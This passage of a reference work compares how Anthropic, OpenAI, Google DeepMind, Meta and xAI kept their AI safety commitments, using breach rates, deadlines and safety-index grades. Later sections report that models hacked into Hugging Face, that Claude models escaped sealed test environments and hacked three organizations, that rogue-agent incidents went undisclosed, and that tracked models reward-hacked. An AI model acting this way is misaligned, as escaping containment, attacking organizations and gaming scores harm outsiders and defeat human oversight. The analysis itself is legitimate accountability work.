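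| Google DeepMind | **3**: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | **10**: adds Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 | **16**: adds two later versions each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and two releases of Deep Think |
| xAI | **3**: Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.20 | **8**: adds Grok 3 mini, Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1, Grok 4.3 | **9**: adds Grok 4 Heavy |
| Meta | **2**: Llama 4 Maverick, Muse Spark | **3**: adds Llama 4 Scout | **3** |

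How developers name their models affects these totals. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1.24 points above Opus 4, and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.25 points above the March version. The gains are practically identical, but Opus 4.1 counts as a flagship because Anthropic gave it a new number, while the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro counts only as an update.

Releases also differ in how dangerous they are. The count of all new models gives GPT-4.1 nano, with an index score of 131, the same weight as GPT-5.5, with 159. Smaller models can also require less safety work before release. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out after this count ends, for biological and chemical risks with automated tests only, because the model was not at the frontier. It also concluded that Sonnet 5.5 was below its higher risk thresholds partly because Opus 5.5, a generally stronger model,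 was below them too. A company that releases many small models can therefore enlarge its denominator with little extra safety work.

Excluding small models would go too far, though. Anthropic notes that a less capable model can still behave in ways its developer did not intend, and Haiku 5.5 beat the larger Opus 5 on one part of a biology test. The only breach in the strict count involves a specialized coding model.

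Once a company publishes a model's weights, people can keep copies, so the company can't withdraw the model if a late safety test finds a problem. It can still withdraw a hosted model. systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, an unofficial list, records that the government-ordered suspension of Claude Fable 5 began three days after its release and that access began to return on July 1. Five of the new models in the table have open weights: gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and the two Llama 4 models.

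Extra weight for open releases should apply to breaches that involve open models, not to the number of releases. If each open release counted as three in the denominator, Google's 10 new models would become 14 and its breach rate would fall, so Google would benefit from releasing models that it can't take back. Weighting the breaches would change nothing here, because none of the release-linked entries involves an open model.

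### The rates

A breach should enter the numerator only if the release it concerns is in the denominator. Otherwise the late Deep Research report would count against OpenAI's six flagships, although Deep Research isn't one of them. With that rule, the release-linked entries in the broad count give these rates:

| Release count | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Worst to best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
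| New flagships | 1/6 = 0.167 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 0/3 = 0 | Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| All new models | 2/17 = 0.118 | 1/10 = 0.100 | 1/8 = 0.125 | xAI, OpenAI, Google |
| All models plus significant updates | 3/23 = 0.130 | 2/16 = 0.125 | 1/9 = 0.111 | OpenAI, Google, xAI |

Anthropic and Meta have release counts but no entries, so they have no rate or rank. All these rates are this reference's own calculations, and nobody appears to have published a ratio of breaches to releases for these companies. The Future of Life Institute assesses risk testing only for current flagship models, and The Midas Project lists violations without calculating rates.

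Each of the three ranked companies is worst under one definition of a release. Google is worst on flagships because it released only three and its report on one of them was late. xAI goes from best to worst when all new models count, because that adds Grok Code Fast 1. When updates also count, OpenAI is worst because of Deep Research, while Google gains both the Deep Think entry and six more releases. The gaps in the lower two rows are so small that one more breach or a few more releases would change the ranking.

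On the strict count of breaches, Grok Code Fast 1 is the only release that still counts as one. xAI therefore ranks worst on the two broader counts of releases, and no developer has a breach among flagship models.

The choice of definition also settles some disputes the ledger left open. Counting only flagship models in effect means accepting OpenAI's defense that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, since it scored below OpenAI's earlier o1. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project disagreed, telling TechCrunch (2025) that the model's performance gains made a safety report more important. Anyone who agrees with him should prefer the count of all new models.

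The order is sensitive to several other choices:

- If every release-linked breach stays in the numerator regardless of which releases count, Google is worst on flagships (0.67) and on all new models (0.20), ahead of OpenAI and then xAI both times.
- Companies often launch several models on the same day, sometimes with one report for all of them, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. If each launch day counts once, OpenAI has 11 launches of new models, Google 9 and xAI 7. OpenAI then becomes worst at 0.18, ahead of xAI at 0.14 and Google at 0.11.
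- *Models Table*, a running list of AI models, includes two further OpenAI models, GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.4-Cyber. Adding them would lower OpenAI's rate on the broadest count to 0.120, and Google would take its place as worst.

xAI's rate has a further problem. Its honesty limit was in force only from August 2025 until June 2026, and Grok 3, Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 all came out before that. Measured against the five releases it covered, the breach rate for that one promise is at least 1 in 5.

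A rate of broken promises also misses releases where the company had promised little. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 and earlier versions without publicly disclosed safety testing, and described this as an apparent break with industry standards. The ledger leaves those releases out because an industry standard isn't a promise. If the earlier versions included Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini, counting each missing report as a failure would mean xAI failed at 4 of its 8 new models. By contrast, systems-analysis.ru lists a system card for all 12 Claude models in the count. That suggests Anthropic kept its promise to publish model cards, although the list doesn't show whether each card was ready on release day.

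OpenAI's Pro models show how hard it can be to define a release. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* complains that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a safety report only for its sibling, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The post describes Pro as likely the best model in the world in several areas but considers catastrophic misuse highly unlikely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names only that model in its title, but if Pro is the same model with more computing power, the card may cover most of what matters. The ledger doesn't include the case. Adding it would raise OpenAI's rate on the broadest count to 4/23, or 0.17, and leave its other two rates unchanged.

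### Whether a fast pace is an excuse

If Firm E releases ten models and breaks its promises on one, and Firm F releases twenty and breaks them on two, both have a rate of 0.1 breaches per release. But Firm F has let the public down twice as many times, and it chose to release the extra models.

The objection is stronger if haste causes the breaches. TechCrunch cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI, under competitive pressure, had cut the time and resources it gave its safety testers. Gallagher sees a consistent pattern of companies setting aside safety commitments that conflict with shipping a model. If that is right, extra releases help cause the breaches, and dividing by the number of releases rewards a company for rushing.

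The rate is a reasonable measure for a customer who uses only one model, because the odds of a breach for that model are the same at Firm E and Firm F. A regulator has more reason to look at the total, because the public is exposed to every model a company ships. OpenAI could have avoided the GPT-4.1 breach at any release pace by holding the model back until it had a system card.

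## Counting only commitments with a date

A calendar date avoids disputes over what counts as a release or where one commitment ends and the next begins. It would also have made it harder for Google to defend its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A promise counts as dated here if it names a day, a public event with a known day, or a regular interval. Promises to do something before a release don't count, because the company picks the release day and can move it.

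### The Seoul deadline

Only one dated promise came from all five companies. In Seoul in May 2024, they and eleven others agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". Under the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies also have to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they will stay below them, and set out what they will do if a model reaches one.

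The summit opened in Paris on February 10, 2025, and The Midas Project used that day as the deadline. But the UK's AI Security Institute describes the promise as one to publish "before" the summit, which would make the deadline February 9. The difference matters only for xAI, whose draft framework is dated February 10.

| Company | Document | Published | Days late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 0 (about 17 months early) |
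| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | 0 (about 14 months early) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 17, 2024 | 0 (269 days early) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 3, 2025 | 0 (7 days early) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, draft | February 10, 2025 | 0 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, full version | August 20, 2025 | 191 |

Three of the five had a framework before they signed. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's framework dates from September 2023 and was the first of its kind. Google DeepMind (2024) announced its own four days before the UK and South Korean governments published the Seoul list. The deadline required these companies to do no more than improve an existing document.

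AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to February 3, but Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) dates it to July 14. The February date probably belongs to the original version, which is the one that matters for the deadline.

The deadline seems to have had some effect. When Meta published its framework, the forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* predicted that several more would follow within the week, as companies tried to look like they were meeting their Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced the second version of Google's framework the next day, and xAI's draft is dated six days after that. But an undated copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, names seven signatories that still had none.

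### What the Midas Project graded

The Midas Project published its grades on February 19, 2025, nine days after the deadline. According to the press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six of the sixteen companies got an F. Ten, including Meta and xAI, had failed to publicly fulfill every component of the promise. The release gives no letter grades for OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, so it can't be used to rank the five. It says risk thresholds were vague at every company and names OpenAI as an example.

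Meta is hard to classify because it published a week early but, in the Midas Project's view, still fell short. Meta (2025), however, described its framework as in line with the commitment, and the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* commended the company for fulfilling it. The center still found it strange that the framework dealt only with misuse and ignored what AI agents might do by themselves. It also thought Meta had narrowed its thresholds by counting only models that would "uniquely" enable a threat.

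The parties to this dispute agree on the date but disagree about whether the document Meta delivered was the one it had promised. Dated commitments are easy to compare only when they specify what is due as clearly as the deadline.

Publishing a framework is also different from following it. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers. OpenAI's was still in progress, and the institute couldn't tell how far Google and Meta had got. So xAI, which finished its framework last, claimed to be further along in implementing it than OpenAI, which had published its own fourteen months before the deadline.

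### xAI's draft and its replacement

xAI published something by the first day of the summit, but it was mostly a plan for a framework. In the draft, xAI (2025) says it expects the policy to apply to "future models not currently in development". That excluded every Grok model then in use, as well as any that xAI was already building.

Each of the eleven thresholds in xAI's draft has a letter in place of a number, with an example beside it. For the honesty benchmark MASK, the threshold is "<X% lying on MASK (e.g. <50%)". xAI said it would set the thresholds for malicious use in a future version and that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed". It also kept the option of releasing a model that exceeded a threshold if the expected benefits outweighed the risks.

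xAI's draft met the Seoul deadline only if a placeholder counts as a threshold. METR's list includes the draft among the published policies, while the Midas Project counted xAI among the companies that fell short. The Midas Project has the better argument, because the Seoul text asks companies to set out thresholds and the draft's "X%" doesn't specify one.

The draft also set a deadline of xAI's own, as the company planned to release an updated version "within three months". Çelebi reported that The Midas Project noticed when that deadline, May 10, passed without one. The full version is dated August 20, 102 days after that deadline and 191 days after the Paris one. Gallagher describes it as six months past xAI's "self-imposed deadline for the Seoul Commitments", but this conflates the two deadlines, because the six months run from the Paris deadline, which came three months before the one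 xAI set itself.

xAI could reply that "we plan to" expresses an intention and isn't a promise. On Zhu's ranking of verbs, it would be weaker than "will". There is a smaller doubt about the starting date, because another copy of the draft from xAI (2025) is dated February 20 and contains the same sentence. Counting from that copy, the update was 92 days late.

The delay mattered because xAI released Grok 4 during it. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Grok 4's scores on cybersecurity tests were well above the example thresholds in the draft. If xAI had turned those examples into rules by May, it would have had to explain in July why it was releasing the model anyway.

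The August version doesn't have those thresholds. In it, xAI (2025) sets only two numerical conditions for deployment, the limit on answering restricted queries and the MASK limit, which is unchanged from the example in the draft six months earlier. Gallagher calls the August version more complete, while AI Lab Watch says the biggest change was the loss of the test thresholds. Both descriptions are fair, because the new version covers models that people actually use and states firm conditions but has fewer numbers. After each condition, xAI says it plans to add more thresholds but no longer says when.

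### The other dated promises

The next table lists the other dated promises. Because there are so few, it includes some from before February 2025, when the ledger starts. "Late" means the company delivered after the deadline, and "missed" means the deadline passed and the company still hasn't delivered. A verdict can therefore change from "missed" to "late". In June 2025, for example, xAI's update would have been listed as missed.

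| Company | Promise | Due | What happened | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Evaluate models at least every three months | During 2024 | One set of evaluations came 3 days late | Late |
| Google DeepMind | "Aim" to implement its first framework fully | "Early 2025" | Google says it has implemented it | On time, by its own account |
| xAI | Update its draft framework | May 10, 2025 | Published August 20, 2025 | Late |
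| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months | First period ended by August 24, 2026 | See below | No verdict |
| Anthropic | Yearly outside review of its compliance | February 2027 | | Not yet due |
| OpenAI | A fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for alignment research | July 2027 | The team reportedly never got it | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Outside evaluators working inside the company | No fixed day | Pledged September 2026 | Not yet due |
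| Anthropic, xAI | Framework under California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Published before the law took effect | On time (legal duty) |
| All five | Framework under New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | | Not yet due (legal duty) |

No promise in the table counts as missed, although some people would say OpenAI's pledge on computing power should. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling very capable AI, over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received its share. On a plain reading of the date, though, OpenAI has until July 2027, so the pledge does not yet count as missed even though the team is gone. OpenAI could still keep it fairly easily, because a fifth of what it had in 2023 is a much smaller part of what it has now.

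Anthropic disclosed its own lapse when it announced a new version of its policy in October 2024. It said that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and judged the risk to be minimal. Outsiders could not have caught this, because Anthropic tracked the interval internally. Google had a similar rule. Albergotti (2024) reports in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that Google would re-evaluate a model after every six-fold increase in computing power or three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Only Google knows when either happened, so the absence of a recorded lapse doesn't show that it kept to the schedule.

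Google's aim to implement its framework by early 2025 is also hard to check from outside. Google says in *Responsible AI* that it has done so, and the table relies on that statement. "Early 2025" is vague enough that a delay of several weeks might not have counted as missing the deadline.

In its new Risk Reports, Anthropic covers all its public models and some internal ones, and explains why it went ahead with them. Williams and Freund describe the three-to-six-month schedule as part of version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic released on February 24, 2026. Six months from then is August 24. But the policy has since reached version 3.4, and to be fair, each report has to be judged by the schedule that applied to it. The missing verdict in the table doesn't mean that a report was late. The table also leaves out the goals for the coming months and years in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap,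 because Anthropic says they aren't hard commitments.

Deadlines set by law are the easiest to check. xAI (2025) last updated its framework for SB 53 on December 30, 2025, two days before the law took effect. Anthropic also published its framework shortly before that date. The other three developers already had frameworks on their websites, so whether they complied on January 1 depends on what those frameworks contained.

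### On-time share and days late

The simplest measure is the share of settled promises that a company kept on time. The table below uses the Seoul deadline and the voluntary promises that have a verdict. It leaves out the legal duties because companies didn't choose them. xAI has two rows because its draft can be read as keeping the promise or as breaking it. The shares were calculated for this report.

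| Company | Settled promises | On time | On-time share | Longest delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 days |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0 days |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 days |
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 50% | 3 days |
| xAI, if the draft met the Seoul deadline | 2 | 1 | 50% | 102 days |
| xAI, if it didn't | 2 | 0 | 0% | 191 days |

If xAI's draft framework counts, Anthropic and xAI tie for last, because a count of late promises adds one for each company. Anthropic finished some tests three days late, while xAI went more than three months past its own deadline without a finished framework and released a major model in that time. Even xAI's full 191-day delay, about 64 times as long as Anthropic's, would add only one to the count.

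Measuring the delay in days separates the two companies. With the draft counted, xAI's average delay is 51 days per settled promise, against 1.5 for Anthropic. They also differ when the delay is measured as a share of the time allowed. xAI gave itself 89 days and took 191, an overrun of about 115%, while Anthropic overran a three-month interval by about 3%.

Counting days late can also mislead. If the draft doesn't count, xAI missed two deadlines with a single document, and adding 191 days to 102 would count the 102 days twice, so the longest delay is a safer measure than the total. Delays of the same length can carry different risks. Three days without a finished test of a powerful model could in principle be more dangerous than three months without a policy document, although Anthropic saw little risk in this case.

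Anthropic's on-time share is also 50% partly because it was honest about the three-day delay. If it had said nothing, the share would be 100%. The table also counts a repeating promise once, although Anthropic had to meet the interval each time. Suppose four sets of evaluations fell due before October 2024 and three were on time. Counting each set separately, along with the Seoul deadline, would give Anthropic four out of five, or 80%. Nobody outside the company knows the real number, so the 50% shouldn't carry much weight.

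### Companies choose which promises to date

A company can also protect its on-time share by setting deadlines only for promises it expects to keep, or by setting none. There are signs of both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed up to a Seoul deadline that they had already largely met. xAI missed a deadline it had set itself, then wrote its plans for further thresholds without one. METR found that xAI's framework also has no schedule for evaluations, so neither the thresholds nor the evaluations can be counted as late. Anthropic did set an interval for its evaluations, and its only recorded delay was in meeting that interval.

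Most safety promises have no deadline. Of the 15 promises scored for specificity earlier, only Anthropic's promise to reassess its models sets a regular interval. With so few promises to count, the share a company kept on time is weak evidence about the rest of its framework.

Dates still have some value as evidence. A company takes a small, voluntary risk when it sets a date, and keeping ten dated promises deserves more credit than keeping one. The table above shows the number of settled promises beside the share, which at least makes it clear that OpenAI's 100% and Meta's 100% each rest on a single promise that several other companies also kept.

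It would help more to use only deadlines that someone else set and that apply to every company. The companies agreed to the Seoul date, but none could pick its own. But on that deadline alone, four companies tie and xAI's place depends on its draft, so the fairest version of the method provides almost no information about the other four. New York's law will add a second common date in January 2027. The companies will still write the documents themselves, however, and Anthropic's thin compliance document for California shows that a company can meet such a date without promising much.

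Deadlines also apply mostly to documents. No deadline applied to the safeguards that OpenAI allegedly left out of GPT-5.3-Codex, or to the models that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has a perfect on-time share but also the highest broad count in the ledger.

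## Grading safety conduct regardless of what was promised

Every method so far starts from a promise, so none of them counts harm that a company never promised to prevent, however serious. The ledger omits two cases raised by reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. They criticized xAI over reports that Grok had mass-produced child sexual abuse material and that people had used it to make fake nude images, some of them of minors. They also cited a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over children's safety.

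Grading conduct avoids this problem because the grade depends on what a company does, whatever it has said. It also stops companies from benefiting when they promise nothing. The French developer Mistral, which is not one of the five compared here, has published no safety framework, so outsiders have few promises to check it against. Mistral would do well on a count of breaches, but it came last of nine companies in the index.

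Grades also separate Anthropic and Meta, which both have blank records in the ledger. Anthropic's score on the index is twice Meta's.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The summer 2026 edition covers 37 indicators in six domains. Staff at the institute gathered evidence up to June 3 from company documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey they sent to the companies. Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies, each in the domains closest to their expertise. They graded against fixed standards, not against the other companies, and each chose how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

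| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current Harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety Frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential Safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability (4) | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information Sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
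| **Overall, summer 2026** | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| **Overall, winter 2025** | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades because the institute rounds down. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in winter to a C when its score dropped by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. The 2.28 is a C in the results table, although it appears as a C+ in one passage of the report.

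In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition among its recent projects. The institute publishes two editions a year, and the previous winter edition came out in December, so the next may appear soon.

Between the two editions, the top three kept their order and their scores barely moved. Meta and xAI changed places.

### Where promises still count

The institute says two of the domains are about conduct. Risk Assessment covers "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". On biological and chemical weapons, for example, the reviewers could see that OpenAI had listed nine checks on GPT-5.5. Meta had concluded that its model Muse Spark would be high-risk without safeguards and moderate or lower with them. xAI had reported test scores for Grok 4.1 but had not assigned it a risk level. Current Harms covers real incidents, military use and results on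 outside safety benchmarks, among other things.

Promises come back in through the other domains. All four indicators under Safety Frameworks grade a company's published policy. Under Information Sharing, five of the ten indicators give credit for signing or submitting something:

- a report to the G7 on how the company manages risk;
- the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI;
- the Seoul commitments;
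- an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe;
- the institute's own survey.

That makes 9 of the 37 indicators. If reviewers gave every indicator in a domain equal weight, these nine would make up a quarter of the overall score, because Safety Frameworks counts for a sixth and half of Information Sharing for another twelfth. The true figure depends on weights the reviewers haven't published. Some indicators in other domains also grade documents, such as a company's whistleblowing policy.

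Signing a safety commitment can earn a company credit. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, but each got a D- under Safety Frameworks, partly for signing safety commitments and partly for having safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, got a D.

Companies also earn the credit whether or not they follow the document. In the winter edition, the only progress the Future of Life Institute highlighted at xAI was formalizing and publishing its framework. xAI had already exceeded that framework's honesty limit with Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, before the institute stopped collecting evidence on November 8.

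### How much the documents matter

One way to estimate the effect is to compare the two conduct domains (Risk Assessment and Current Harms) with the two that depend most on documents (Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing). The averages below were calculated for this reference from the published letter grades. They leave out Existential Safety and Governance, which mix policies with practice.

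| Company | Winter 2025, conduct | Winter 2025, documents | Summer 2026, conduct | Summer 2026, documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.65 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| OpenAI | 2.35 | 2.65 | 2.15 | 2.50 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Meta | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| xAI | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Because the letters round down, each grade may understate the real score by up to 0.4, or by up to 0.7 for an F.

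In summer 2026, every company scored higher on documents than on conduct. The ranking was the same on both, except that OpenAI and Google tied on conduct. The gap between the two scores was only partly related to how clear the promises were. Google's promises were the vaguest on the four-point scale and its gap was the smallest (0.20), but xAI's promises were the second vaguest and its gap was the largest (0.65).

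In winter 2025 the documents changed the order of Meta and xAI. Meta was well ahead on conduct but well behind on documents, and both gaps are too large to come from rounding. xAI beat Meta in only one domain, Information Sharing, where it got a C to Meta's D-. Without that domain, the letter grades average 0.92 for Meta and 0.66 for xAI.

That winter, xAI had answered the institute's survey and Meta hadn't. In summer, Meta answered and xAI didn't, and Meta's grade for Information Sharing rose to a D+ while xAI's fell to a D. Sixteen of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing policies, so the answers are also evidence for the Governance domain, where Meta rose from a D to a D+ and xAI fell from a D to an F. Meta's conduct average slipped a little. Some of Meta's rise to fourth place therefore seems to come from telling the institute more. Small changes between the editions don't mean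 much, though, because the institute added two indicators to Current Harms, and two reviewers left the panel while one joined.

On this evidence, the index mostly avoids the bias against companies that make clear promises. A precise framework can raise a company's grade, since one indicator is based on whether thresholds are concrete and measurable, and the method does not count breaches of the framework. The index does have a milder bias in favor of companies that publish documents and answer questions.

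### Other scorecards

Stelling and colleagues graded only the companies' published frameworks, so their scores don't measure conduct. They rank the companies in the same order as the index, except that Meta is one percentage point ahead of Google. This is weak confirmation, because the institute took its Safety Frameworks indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and her colleagues work. AI Lab Watch's scorecard does consider what companies do, but it was last updated in September 2025.

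The Frontier Hazard Tracker, a newer scorecard run by the AI security company Gray Swan, tests companies' models rather than reviewing their documents. It compares leading models on 17 criteria. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how the models behave as agents, with open models doing worst.

Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task it was given. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google did well on a different test, in which attacks that hide instructions in a prompt to change a model's behavior succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time.

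| Scorecard | What it grades | Order, best to worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | Conduct and documents | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI |
| The same, two conduct domains | Testing and harms | Anthropic, then OpenAI and Google tied, Meta, xAI |
| Stelling and colleagues | Published frameworks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker, reward hacking | Behavior of models | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google (no data for Meta) |

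Anthropic and OpenAI lead all four rankings, although OpenAI ties with Google for second on conduct. xAI is last in three and second to last on the tracker. Google's and Meta's positions vary the most. Google's last place on reward hacking comes from a Flash model, which is smaller than its flagship.

### The reviewers' judgment

Nobody outside the institute can recompute the index, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and reviewers set their own weights. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, released every score in their White House study. The order of the top three is still fairly secure. Google would catch OpenAI only if the domain grades shifted by a combined 1.6 points, or about five steps the size of C to C+. xAI's lead over Meta in winter was much less secure, since a shift of little more than one step in a single domain would have erased it.

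The panel's attention also seems to have been uneven. The new indicator on military use applies to every company, but the institute says the reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic, which had publicly set limits on such work. They did not do so for xAI, which had committed to military AI "without ideological constraints". The reviewers also disagreed about how to judge a company's silence. On governance at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

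Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Some indicators do favor companies that share the panel's outlook. One gives credit to leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another assesses a company's stance on safety regulation. A company that honestly thinks the danger is exaggerated will lose marks on both. But removing the Existential Safety domain, where this matters most, leaves the order of the five companies unchanged.

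Mistral objected that the index penalizes open models and told Axios that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, since one indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and this is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the model. Mistral could have made its case in the survey, but Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said his team had contacted the company about it "many, many times" and got no response, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

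### Conduct that nobody has disclosed

Undetected failures can distort grades as well as breach counts. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own records and found that several Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked into three organizations. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* dates the earliest escape to April, before the index stopped collecting evidence. The reviewers couldn't have taken the escapes into account because Anthropic hadn't yet noticed them.

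OpenAI's case may be worse. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that outside researchers found further incidents of rogue agents and say OpenAI knew about them and kept them quiet. The index had ranked OpenAI first in Risk Assessment. A company that doesn't look for such incidents, or doesn't report them, can get a better grade than one that does both.

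### Whether a company's word is reliable

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. They also don't measure how well a company keeps its promises. Suppose two companies do exactly the same safety work, but one promised only that much and the other promised twice as much. A grade for conduct alone treats them as equals. Someone choosing a model to use today may not care about the difference, but a government asking for a new pledge should, and so should an employee who joined because of an old one.

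Among the three companies with ledger entries, the index reverses the ranking from the broad count. OpenAI has the most entries (4) and the highest score of the three, Google is second on both, and xAI has the fewest entries (1) and the lowest score. This would fit the idea that companies that promise and publish more also give critics more to find. But with only three companies, an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in six.

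A developer can weaken a promise and still get a better grade. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, although reviewers in the summer faulted the company for weakening its pledge to pause.

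## Whether a withdrawn commitment counts as a broken one

Every count of breaches, and every rate based on one, depends on how withdrawn promises are treated. Suppose a company makes ten promises and fails to keep two. It has broken 2 of 10, or 20%. If it withdraws those two before they fall due but behaves the same way, a count that leaves them out gives 0 of 8, or 0%.

An analyst can prevent this by keeping each promise on the list in its original wording and comparing the company's conduct with that wording, even after the company changes it. On this frozen list, the company has still broken 2 of 10 promises.

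The numerator and denominator have to come from the same list of promises. If a company makes ten promises, breaks two, and then deletes those two from its policy, a ledger of breaches will still include both, but the current policy will contain only eight promises. Dividing 2 by 8 gives a rate of 25%, although the company broke 20% of the promises it made.

Freezing the list also preserves a company's credit for promises it removed because it had kept them. Anthropic had a goal of launching "moonshot" research projects on security. In April 2026, it replaced that goal with more detailed ones because it had launched the projects. The old goal would count as met on a frozen list but would not appear on a current one.

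### What Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. If the company became able to build a more capable model before it had the matching safeguards, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

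The promise always had an exception, which widened over time. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic at first allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward an imminent global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

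With version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, Anthropic reversed the starting point. Under the old policy it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new policy it begins with weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund's account of the rewrite includes four withdrawals:

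- the promise to pause;
- the promise to protect model weights against theft by state-level attackers (Level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND);
- the promise to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company;
- the practice of setting out safeguards for two capability levels ahead, since the new policy covers only the next one.

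Much of this remains as recommendations for the whole industry, but in the current version, 3.4, Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons and added a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

### The defense of the change

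Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: the evidence about danger was ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company couldn't meet the higher requirements alone. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but its results were also unclear, partly because stronger models had come out by the time such a study finished.

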